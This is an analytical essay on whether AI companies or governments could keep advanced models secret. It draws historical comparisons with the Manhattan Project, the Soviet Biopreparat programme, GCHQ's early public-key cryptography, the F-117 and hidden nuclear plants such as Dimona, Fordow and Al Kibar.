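The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949. Historians disagree about how much later this would have happened without espionage. David Holloway cites estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb on their own by 1951 or 1952, so the spies would have saved them two or three years. Michael Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time, because the scientists checked and rechecked everything the spies supplied in case it was disinformation. Wellerstein leans toward Gordin's view because he thinks that getting a bomb depends mostly on how many resources a country commits to it.

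Even on Gordin's view, the spies removed a lot of uncertainty. Two independent sources had delivered the same design, which must have reassured scientists who had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. The design also helped with a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, since the Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was better suited to making plutonium, which the design used, than to enriching uranium for the simpler type of bomb.

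The effect of the spies is hard to separate from that of the American government's own disclosure. On 11 August 1945 the government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project that explained much of the physics and revealed the scale of the effort. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, officials thought releasing some information would make it easier to protect the rest. Soviet engineers used the Smyth Report as a checklist of the problems they had to solve.

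The table shows when each audience learned of the project, and how much.

| Date | Audience | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Flerov, in the Soviet Union | That American fission research had probably become a bomb project |
| By February 1943 | Soviet officials | Details of the secret work at Berkeley |
| February 1944 | Three leaders of the House | The weapon, its cost and its place in the war |
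| March 1944 | Readers of the *Cleveland Press* | That Oppenheimer ran a secret laboratory at Los Alamos |
| June 1944 | Four leading senators | The same as the House leaders |
| 1944–45 | Soviet intelligence | The design of the plutonium bomb and ways to make the material for it |
| 6 August 1945 | The public, most of Congress and most of the workers | That the United States had built and used an atomic bomb |
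| 11 August 1945 | Anyone who read the Smyth Report | The basic physics and the scale of the effort |

### How well the comparison holds

An AI company lacks most of what kept the Manhattan Project secret from the public. The official history attributes the workers' silence mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting. A company in peacetime can ask its employees to be loyal to it, but some may feel they owe more to the public, especially if they think the system is dangerous. The company also has no Office of Censorship to get other newspapers to drop the story if a columnist writes about a strange new model.

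On the other hand, the company has much less to hide than Groves, who had to conceal whole towns. A well-known AI company can admit that it is building powerful models, and needs to hide only what they can do and how it made them. Flerov's method also works less well here. He noticed that a field that had published freely had gone quiet, but a company that stopped publishing its methods years ago can start a secret project without any visible change.

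People often argue that AI researchers change jobs too easily for a secret to last. The Manhattan Project's very high staff turnover is weak evidence against this, because most of those who left had poured concrete or watched dials and could not have explained the bomb to anyone. A researcher who leaves an AI company for a rival may take the most valuable knowledge with them. The better comparison is with the couple of thousand people at Los Alamos, several of whom spied even though they lived behind a fence in wartime.

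It would be hard to put AI researchers behind a similar fence. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told Tschirhart and Stockton for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers would sooner join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. By some counts, nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, so a government project with strict background checks might have to reject many of the people it most wanted. Groves faced the same problem with talented Communist sympathisers and usually accepted them.

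Compartmentalisation would also slow an AI company down, as it slowed the physicists. Groves could accept the delay partly because his spies had not found evidence that Germany was close to finishing a bomb. A company with several close competitors may be unwilling to lose even a few months, let alone the eighteen that Szilard complained about.

The largest difference is that a spy could steal the bomb's design but not the factories needed to make its fuel, whereas model weights are already the finished product. About four fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went into producing uranium and plutonium. The Soviet Union had the design in 1945 but still needed four years to build a bomb. A single theft of model weights could therefore be worth far more than anything Fuchs handed over.

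### Can AI laboratories keep out a determined state?

The people who have studied this question are pessimistic, at least about the laboratories as they are now. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. The lowest protects against amateur hackers, and the highest is meant to withstand the best state espionage groups. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told Tschirhart and Stockton that a Manhattan Project for AI would need the highest level. This would mean buildings more secure than most of those where American defence agencies handle classified material. The attackers would include organisations with a thousand or more staff, who can work on one target for years.

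Nevo also said in April 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its secrets, including the weights. A company could keep its secret model disconnected, but thousands of its employees could then no longer use it in their ordinary work, and the company would lose much of the model's benefit. But Nevo thinks the strictest rules would apply only to small groups of staff, because most of the work in a laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights.

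A year later, Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, testified to a commission that advises Congress on China. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) described American AI companies as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Their business also depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their systems. In his view, American laws did little to force them to improve their security, because state laws in California and New York contained only generic requirements for incident reports and abstract cyber defences.

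Lohn thought that China had had limited reason to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing because the best models now offered an advantage in cyber operations. He said that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos, which the public could not yet use, to find out what it could do. Withholding a model may therefore make foreign spies try harder to steal it.

A foreign government could also learn a good deal without stealing the model, from one employee who had used it. Hall claimed late in life that he had originally meant only to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb project existed, and a message like that requires no stolen files. Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union. In a company with 5,300 employees, like Anthropic, one in a thousand would be about five people. Some of them might know nothing useful, but a foreign government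 would need only one who did.

China's interest in American models has limits. Lohn argues that Chinese companies are mainly competing to spread cheap, freely available models around the world, while American companies are competing to build the most capable system regardless of cost. The Chinese government blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 Chinese firms had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently allowed them to buy. Chinese models have also tended to trail the leading American ones by only about half a year. If that gap also holds for models that companies keep internal, China could soon match a secret model on its own, and stealing it would save months rather than years.

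Lohn listed several ways China has acquired AI technology. It has recruited researchers, and Chinese companies have smuggled in chips worth billions of dollars. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused China of using their models' outputs to train copies. Lohn did not report any theft of a leading company's weights. There may have been none, but Groves's security officers also believed, wrongly, that they had lost nothing substantial.

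## Weapons and intelligence programmes that stayed hidden for decades

The American public learned of the atomic bomb about three years after the Army took over the project. Some Cold War secrets lasted much longer. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on illegal germ weapons for about sixteen years before a senior scientist defected and described the programme. British mathematicians invented a kind of encryption that much of the internet now relies on, and their employer kept the invention secret for more than two decades. The US Air Force had a working stealth aircraft for five years before admitting it. All these secrets eventually came out, and nobody knows how many similar ones are still hidden. But they are probably the best evidence that a large or important technical secret can last.

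### A germ weapons programme with 65,000 staff

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was achieving little. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits much of its revival to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Ovchinnikov argued that genetic engineering could make germs more useful as weapons than natural ones. He may have cared more about rescuing Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West's. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. The leadership ordered the new programme in a secret decree in 1971.

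In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, make or transfer biological weapons. Britain had proposed a treaty with a system for checking compliance, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it, according to slides from a book presentation at the University of Maryland (2013). In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, to run much of the new weapons work. In 1975 the Soviet Union ratified the treaty and declared that it had no biological weapons.

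At its height the programme employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at 40 to 50 facilities (Smithson 2025, *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*). About 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat and 15,000 for the Ministry of Defence. The whole programme had about twelve times as many staff as Anthropic had in September 2026.

Biopreparat used several layers of cover story, which its managers called legends. The open legend was that an institute did civilian research, and about 15% of the work really was civilian. Staff with some clearance heard the closed legend, that they were developing defences against germ weapons, work the treaty allowed. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, an institute that studied viruses, 30 people out of 4,200 had that clearance.

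Many of the others guessed. Igor Domaradski, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said only someone very naive could fail to understand what the work was for. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred scientists from the programme, describes newcomers who found it odd that they could not talk to colleagues in the next laboratory. But even senior people could be slow to find out. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Vladimir Pasechnik accepted a laboratory in 1974 with an unlimited budget and 400 scientists, and realised what it was for only after it was running.

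Fear probably did more than ignorance to keep these people quiet. The KGB, the Soviet security service, spied on them constantly. Many lived in closed cities that were not on maps, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad. Censors reviewed everything before publication, so an unhappy scientist had no newspaper or member of parliament worth telling. Many objected to the work but did not dare leave.

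Grimes's leak rate of about four in a million per person per year does not easily explain this silence. With 65,000 people, the repaired version of his formula gives a 1.4% chance that the secret would last 16 years. If the staff averaged only half that size over the period, the chance is still 12%. Soviet workers were probably much less likely to talk than the American officials on whom Grimes based his figure, though the Soviet Union could have been lucky.

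KGB officers also told the scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and journalists watched the Army destroy its stocks. When four Soviet officials visited the former weapons laboratories in 1972, they complained that the tour was superficial.

The Americans were partly to blame for this distrust, because until 1971 they had fed Soviet intelligence false hints that a secret programme continued. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a 900-page history of the Soviet programme, call this "a horrendous mistake" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012). If a government or company has lied about secret work, others may not believe it when it says the work has stopped.

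### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The plant was making anthrax, and the wind carried the spores over the southern part of the city. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet officials counted 96 cases and 66 deaths. Nobody knows the true numbers, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

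Officials blamed contaminated meat. This was a plausible cover story because anthrax already occurred in the area's livestock, and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. Officials later tried to explain why more men than women had died. They said that the man of the house got the largest portion of meat and that heavy drinking had damaged men's stomachs.

News of the accident took about six months to reach the West. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces it to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, which in October printed a short report of a germ accident somewhere in Russia. The CIA thought the evidence was too weak to blame a weapons plant. As more details emerged in early 1980, American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the previous spring, which they had held for months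 without recognising their importance. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* reports that a committee of the American intelligence agencies reviewed all their evidence in March 1980. The committee found that the accident had happened at a facility "long suspected" of research on germ weapons, and that a weapons programme was very probably still active there. The State Department accepted that the accident involved germ weapon stocks but disagreed that the programme was still active, because it saw too little evidence of current production. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* claims that Western analysts had missed every clue before 1979, which goes too far if the site had long been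 under suspicion.

The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, who was not convinced by the American theory that some victims had breathed in spores and others had later eaten infected meat. He could find no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The Reagan administration had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called yellow rain in Southeast Asia, a charge that turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented the meat story at meetings in three American cities, and Meselson called it "completely plausible".

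Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him and his colleagues into the city in 1992. Autopsy material showed that victims had inhaled the anthrax. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), his team reported that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Settling the question took thirteen years and the collapse of the Soviet government, although the CIA had answered it more or less correctly in 1980. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had moved its anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and continued it there.

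### What the defector added

Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, although Zilinskas dates this to March. By then the United States had been accusing the Soviet Union for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public 1986 booklet, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, stated that Moscow was running an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence on the subject was meagre and often dubious in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s. Western services had suspected that the programme existed for at least ten years, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed that it was ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated.

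The British and American governments kept Pasechnik's information quiet too. In May 1990 they complained to Moscow privately and said they did not want a public discussion, partly because they feared weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although he was one of only four people who supposedly knew everything about it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, took a draft of the official Soviet denial to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true. The Spectator (1993) printed Pasechnik's name in January 1993 and noted that the British press had not done so before.

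Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation to President Bush in February 1992 and again in a newspaper interview that May. Russia formally admitted it in a joint statement with Britain and the United States in September, about nineteen years after the creation of Biopreparat. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the programme was offensive.

A Western AI company cannot recreate the closed society that helped keep the Soviet programme secret. Its employees can resign, travel and talk to journalists, and many of them could find another job within weeks. An authoritarian state could impose something closer to Soviet conditions on its AI researchers, but a single defector could still reveal the project. Pasechnik's testimony did more to change Western opinion than ten years of satellite pictures and rumours.

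Ambiguous evidence would help an AI company at least as much as it helped Biopreparat. Smithson explains that germ weapons plants have few distinctive features on the outside, and that much of the equipment inside could equally be used to make medicines or beer. It is similarly hard to tell from the outside what a data centre is being used for. Biopreparat needed some real civilian work to make its cover believable, while a large AI company already has a business serving the public.

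Biopreparat also did not have to persuade investors or customers that its research was going well. It got most of its resources from within the Soviet economy, and nobody used its weapons in a war, which would have revealed them. A company that funds its research by selling access to AI has strong reasons to show people what its AI can do.

### Secret mathematics at GCHQ

For most of history, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. This was a serious problem for armies and governments, whose couriers had to carry keys safely around the world. James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

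Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, traces Ellis's idea to an unknown engineer at Bell Telephone, who suggested during the war that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it because they knew exactly what they had added. The sender would not need a key. In January 1970 Ellis wrote an internal report arguing that something similar should be possible with digital messages, but he had no practical way to do it.

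Clifford Cocks, a colleague, found one in November 1973. His method was a close variant of the one now called RSA. In RSA, the receiver chooses two large prime numbers and publishes their product N, along with another number e. To send a message m, written as a number smaller than N, the sender computes mᵉ, divides it by N and sends the remainder. The receiver raises this remainder to a secret power d and divides by N again, which leaves m as the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out d. Nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to find d from N and e alone when the primes are large enough.

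With tiny primes, the arithmetic is short. If the primes are 3 and 11, then N is 33, and e can be 3, which makes d equal to 7. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, worked out a different method in 1974. Two people publicly agree on a prime p and a number g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ after division by p, and the other does the same with a secret number b. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and divides by p again, which gives both of them the remainder of gᵃᵇ. They can use this remainder as a key even if someone listened to the whole exchange.

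Researchers outside government soon made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography and the key exchange in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA in 1977. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* states that Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, which GCHQ revealed only in December 1997.

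| Idea | Found at GCHQ | Found in public | GCHQ's lead | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years | Almost 28 years |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 4 years | 24 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years | At least 23 years |

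The secrecy worked well. In *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997), the American cryptographer Matt Blaze alerted colleagues to Ellis's account, calling it "without a doubt the most interesting paper I've seen in a while". Ellis had written it ten years earlier and died a few days before its release. Diffie accepted that the British had discovered public key cryptography in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ did not publish Ellis's two original reports until March 2016 (Baker, 2016, *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*).

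But GCHQ gained little from being first. In a note of December 1977, quoted by a contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange, Ellis wrote that the method had only now "reached the phase where it is being considered for possible applications". By then anyone could read about it in the open literature. For the next twenty years, the secret was mostly that GCHQ had invented it first.

### How rediscovery shortens a lead

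A technical lead can end because the secret leaks or because somebody else makes the same discovery. Better security helps only against leaks. Suppose a company's method leaks to its competitors at a rate of h per year, and each of k competitors would find it independently at a rate of r per year. If these rates are constant, the lead lasts 1/(h + kr) years on average.

As an invented example, suppose a company's method leaks once every five years on average, and each of its four competitors would need two years on average to find it. Then h is 0.2 and kr is 2, so the average lead is about five and a half months. Stopping every leak would raise the average to six months. A company in a crowded field may therefore gain little from keeping its methods perfectly secret.

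AI laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they are less independent than the formula assumes. Several may reach an idea at about the same time, or all of them may overlook it. A competitor may also discover a method but lack the chips to use it, whereas anyone with a computer could use RSA. Lohn observes that Chinese models tend to trail the leading American ones by about half a year. This is perhaps the best available guide to how long a lead lasts, though it covers only released models.

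Rediscovery does not expose the original project. Diffie and Hellman had no reason to think that anyone at GCHQ had already made the same discovery. An AI company could likewise keep a model secret from the public for years, then find that three competitors had secretly built the same thing.

GCHQ's secret was easy to keep because few people needed to know it and it required no factory or unusual purchases. It was also useful to governments without anyone having to sell it. A new training method could be kept secret in the same way if only a handful of researchers know it and the rest of the company uses the results. However, AI researchers have rival firms bidding for their knowledge, which GCHQ's mathematicians in the 1970s did not. A whole general AI system would be harder to hide than the method behind it, because it needs computing power to run and is valuable mainly when people use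 it.

### A secret aircraft that was also a bestselling toy

The F-117 was the first operational aircraft designed to be very hard to detect on radar. It was developed from a smaller test aircraft, Have Blue, which first flew over Nevada in December 1977, according to Lockheed Martin's *F117 Fast Facts*. The F-117 itself flew in June 1981 and was ready for combat in October 1983. The Air Force based it at Tonopah, a remote test range in the Nevada desert, and flew it mostly at night.

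In August 1980, before the F-117 first flew, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences would struggle to detect. He did not explain how they worked, but from then on anyone interested in military aircraft could reasonably assume that the Pentagon was building one.

In July 1986 an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California. The National Interest's *F-117 Nighthawk* recalls that press speculation then became intense. The toy company Testor sold a plastic kit of what it called the F-19 Stealth Fighter, which became the bestselling model kit of all time. Both the number and the shape were wrong. Testor's plane had smooth curves, while the real one had flat panels angled to deflect radar waves away from the receiver. Many people therefore knew that a stealth aircraft existed but were wrong about what it looked like.

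The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 in November 1988, when it released a photograph and little other information. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* describes how two pilots flew F-117s to a public ceremony in April 1990. By then the plane had been in combat, during the American invasion of Panama, but most people first learned how effective it was during the Gulf War in 1991.

A later article in Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the F-117 one of history's "best-kept military secrets", which is true of its design but less so of its existence and the principle behind it. The public saw no real picture until more than seven years after the first flight, and waited longer for any detail. The principle was public less than three years after Have Blue flew, and the press had strong suspicions about the aircraft at least two years before the government confirmed it.

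AI companies in late 2026 are in a position somewhat like the Pentagon's in 1988. Outsiders know that stronger unreleased models exist but know few details about them. If they guess the rest, they could easily be as wrong as Testor was, in either direction.

The Air Force needed an isolated site because an aircraft has to fly where people may see it. An AI company doesn't need one, since a model never has to leave the data centre. But the Air Force could leave its aircraft at Tonopah for years and still have it ready for a war. An AI company gets no money or research from a model unless someone uses it, and each employee who does learns something about what it can do.

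The F-117 also had only one customer, the government, which paid for it and could punish people who talked about it. Lockheed, which built the plane, was a private company with shareholders and competitors, but it could keep such a large project secret because the government had ordered the secrecy and the project did not depend on sales to the public. An AI company with a similar government contract would be much better placed to hide a general AI system than one that has to raise its own money.

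## Secret nuclear plants and how they were found

Covert nuclear plants are probably the best-documented large technical sites that states have tried to hide. A plant that makes material for nuclear bombs stays in one place for years, whereas the Air Force could keep its stealth aircraft in hangars by day and fly them at night. Foreign intelligence services work hard to find these plants, and when they succeed, their governments often publish some of the evidence.

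There are two main ways to make the material. A reactor produces plutonium, which a separate chemical plant extracts from the used fuel. A centrifuge plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, which concentrates the kind of uranium that bombs need. A question mark in the table means the date is disputed, approximate or based on one government's word.

| Site | Construction began | Foreign service identified it | Public learned | What gave it away |
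|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel (reactor) | Early 1958 | July to December 1960, or 1958? | December 1960 | People who talked, then photographs from the ground |
| Iraq's programme (several sites) | 1980s? | 1991 | 1991 | Inspections after Iraq lost a war |
| Natanz, Iran (centrifuges) | About 2001? | By 2002? | August 2002 | Intelligence work, by unknown means |
| Fordow, Iran (centrifuges) | Between 2002 and 2007? | Some years before 2009? | September 2009 | Intelligence work, by unknown means |
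| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | 2001 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Yongbyon, North Korea (centrifuges) | April 2009? | Not known to have happened | November 2010 | North Korea's decision to show it |

It can be hard to tell who first knew about a secret nuclear plant. An Iranian dissident group usually gets the credit for revealing the one at Natanz, but Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, about the plant.

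### Dimona: clues that nobody put together

France supplied the reactor at Dimona, in Israel's Negev desert. Norway sold Israel the heavy water that this type of reactor needs, and Britain shipped it. The Israelis mainly wanted to hide the project from the United States, which could have pressed France to drop it. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* calls the late American discovery a major blunder. The declassified papers in Cohen and Burr (2015), *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, explain how it happened.

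In March 1958, soon after construction began, the State Department asked its embassy in Tel Aviv to report on all of Israel's nuclear work. The next month the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat that Israel planned to build an "experimental" reactor. American analysts assumed he meant a small research reactor at Soreq, which an American company was building. Somebody then filed the embassy's report under research and development, where a nuclear specialist was unlikely to look.

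In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American atomic energy official about the heavy water. The memo about the conversation didn't reach the top of the State Department until December 1960. A secret source also reported on the desert site in mid-1959, but analysts discounted the information because other claims in the report were false.

The earliest declassified American document that clearly mentions Dimona dates from the summer of 1960. An employee of the company building the Soreq reactor told the embassy he had heard from an Israeli oil executive that the French were building a 60-megawatt reactor near Beersheba. The message took weeks to reach nuclear specialists in Washington, and their request for more information went out with only routine priority. In Paris, a French official denied that France was helping Israel with a power reactor, which was strictly true because Dimona was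 not meant to generate electricity.

Israeli officials told the Americans at various times that the building site was a textile factory, a metallurgical laboratory, a weather station, or part of a new university. Addy Cohen, a treasury official, recalls that he made up the textile factory story on the spot when the American ambassador asked about the site during a helicopter flight.

Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, visited Israel as a consultant in November 1960. He noticed that the Israelis were training far more nuclear staff than their declared programme needed, and he heard one researcher mention work with gram quantities of plutonium. Military attachés also photographed the site, where the reactor's dome was plainly visible. On 8 December, American intelligence agencies concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex at least partly to make plutonium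 for weapons.

The public found out less than two weeks later, when John McCone, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, leaked part of the story to the press. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that the reactor was for peaceful purposes, and complained to the ambassador that in America everybody was told everything.

An internal American review concluded that the agencies could have understood the project at least a year earlier from information they already had. Cohen and Burr think even a year might have mattered, because early American pressure on France and Norway could have ended the project.

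Dino Brugioni, who analysed spy-plane photographs for the CIA, gave a different account. He said that analysts identified the site as probably nuclear in 1958, and that President Eisenhower saw the pictures but did not react. If Brugioni was right, the United States found Dimona within months. The internal review does not mention spy planes, though a more secret version may have done. The anger in the papers from December 1960 suggests that most senior officials were surprised, even if Eisenhower knew.

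After the Americans found the reactor, they still did not know whether Dimona also had a plant for extracting plutonium. McCone's staff believed it did, but Eisenhower's science adviser was unsure, and the question troubled American intelligence for at least another decade. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the embassy that such a plant was finished or nearly so, according to James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. Israel hid Dimona's existence from the Americans for less than three years, or much less if Brugioni was right, but kept them unsure of its capability for far longer.

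### Fordow and Al Kibar: found, then kept quiet

Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. In September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. A few days later the American, British and French leaders publicly denounced the plant. Baker cites a newspaper report that Iran wrote only after learning that Western intelligence services had found the plant.

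American officials said then that they had been following Fordow for several years. They have not explained how they found it, and it is hard to check when they did. The start of construction is also disputed, since Iran said work began in 2007 but the IAEA saw signs of earlier work in satellite pictures. If the officials were right, Iran failed to hide Fordow from the governments it most wanted to deceive, though almost everyone else was unaware of it for years.

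An intelligence service that finds a secret plant early has good reasons to wait before revealing it. A half-finished tunnel could be for many things, so Iran could have denied an early accusation and moved the work elsewhere. Waiting also protects whoever supplied the information. But while the services waited, IAEA inspectors may not have known about the plant, in which case they could not ask to see it, and Iran was eventually able to announce it first.

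The discovery of Fordow made people look for more plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argues that Fordow was too small to be much use on its own, for either power stations or bombs, so it was probably one of several. In November 2009 Iran announced that it would build ten more. Western commentators dismissed this as bravado, but a few months later, when Washington was seeking support for sanctions, they treated it as an alarming threat, though the evidence had hardly changed.

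The dates are firmer for Al Kibar, a reactor in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates. The American government presented its evidence on 24 April 2008 in a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*. Space War's *Syrian reactor was almost operational* reports that construction began in 2001 and that North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria by 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, American intelligence began collecting information about this cooperation in 2001 but had nothing that identified the building as a reactor until spring 2007. Israel bombed it that September, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel.

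The American government said nothing publicly about the reactor for another seven months. Officials told The Washington Times (2008) that they had feared publicity would provoke Syria into retaliating. Leading members of Congress complained about the secrecy. The public knew that Israel had bombed something, but independent analysts had so little evidence that they called the target the "box on the Euphrates". *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), an Arms Control Wonk blog post from the time of the briefing, said "Well, finally, some evidence" in response to news of photographs from inside the building.

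These photographs showed vertical tube openings in the top of the reactor, arranged like those in a North Korean reactor. Michigan Public (2008) describes another picture, in which the head of North Korea's reactor fuel plant poses in Syria with the head of the Syrian atomic energy commission. President Bashar Assad denied everything. The Washington Times reported that he asked whether anyone would put a nuclear site in open desert "under the watch of satellites". But satellites could photograph only the outside of the building, and the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described the reactor as "carefully hidden from view".

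### Why centrifuges are harder to find

A reactor gives off far more heat than a centrifuge plant that makes material for the same number of bombs. The IAEA assumes that one bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. As a rule of thumb, a reactor built to make plutonium produces about one gram a day for each megawatt of heat. To make 8 kilograms in 300 days, it has to run at about 27 megawatts and release all that heat into a river or the air.

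Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the unit engineers use to measure enrichment work. At about 100 kilowatt-hours per unit, a realistic figure for a fairly good centrifuge, a plant doing this in a year would use 500,000 kilowatt-hours, or 57 kilowatts on average. Even if inefficient centrifuges and the rest of the building used ten times as much, the plant would give off only about a fiftieth of the reactor's heat.

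A reactor also needs heavy shielding and a cooling system, while centrifuges fit into any large hall or tunnel. Extracting plutonium from used fuel releases radioactive gases that can drift a long way. Centrifuges work in a near vacuum, so a leak mostly lets air in rather than gas out. Baker notes that enrichment scatters distinctive particles detectable from some distance, but someone has to take samples in the right area first.

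North Korea put a centrifuge hall in the middle of Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site. Hecker's *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) describes how his hosts showed the hall to him and two Stanford colleagues on 12 November 2010 and said it had 2,000 centrifuges. According to a news report, *Scientist: North Korea Secretly Built New Nuclear Facility* (2010), the North Koreans told him they had started work in April 2009 and finished a few days before he arrived. Hecker had expected a couple of dozen centrifuges, he said in the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010). *Hinge Points*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says the plant was "built unnoticed by the world".

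North Korea said publicly in 2009 that it was enriching uranium, but the announcement did not expose the plant. Hecker's slides for a talk, *Return trip to North Korea* (2010), quote an official who told him that nobody had believed the announcement, "including you, Dr. Hecker". Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea's Mixed Messages* (2010) argues that North Korea chose Yongbyon because it wanted to show the plant off, and notes that it had also built a new guest house there. If so, North Korea meant to keep the hall secret only temporarily.

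North Korea may have a better-hidden plant elsewhere. *North Korea from 30000 feet*, which tracks construction at Yongbyon in overhead images, concludes that the country must also have a smaller, undisclosed centrifuge plant. This is very plausible, because installing 2,000 centrifuges in nineteen months would be hard without earlier practice.

A plant that uses a lot of electricity can also escape notice. Iraq's main enrichment method used big electromagnets, which need much more power than centrifuges, but the programme stayed largely hidden until the 1991 war.

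### Are many nuclear secrets still hidden?

Most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect the nuclear sites they declare. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under these basic agreements without the inspectors noticing. After the Iraq case, the IAEA introduced a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors request access to almost any location. Baker finds no known major failure under the protocol but calls it nearly untested, because no state is known to have tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the protocol.

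Inspectors also depend heavily on intelligence agencies. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated facilities that turned out to be secret nuclear sites. The IAEA's ordinary inspections did not produce the first evidence in any of the four. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council because Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

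Baker admits that the public would not know about a well-kept nuclear secret, but he gives two reasons to think there are few. A state that wants the bomb for deterrence or prestige has to tell others it has one. New leaders, or old leaders with new incentives, may also reveal past programmes, as happened to some extent in Brazil, Iraq, Libya, South Africa and Yugoslavia. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it.

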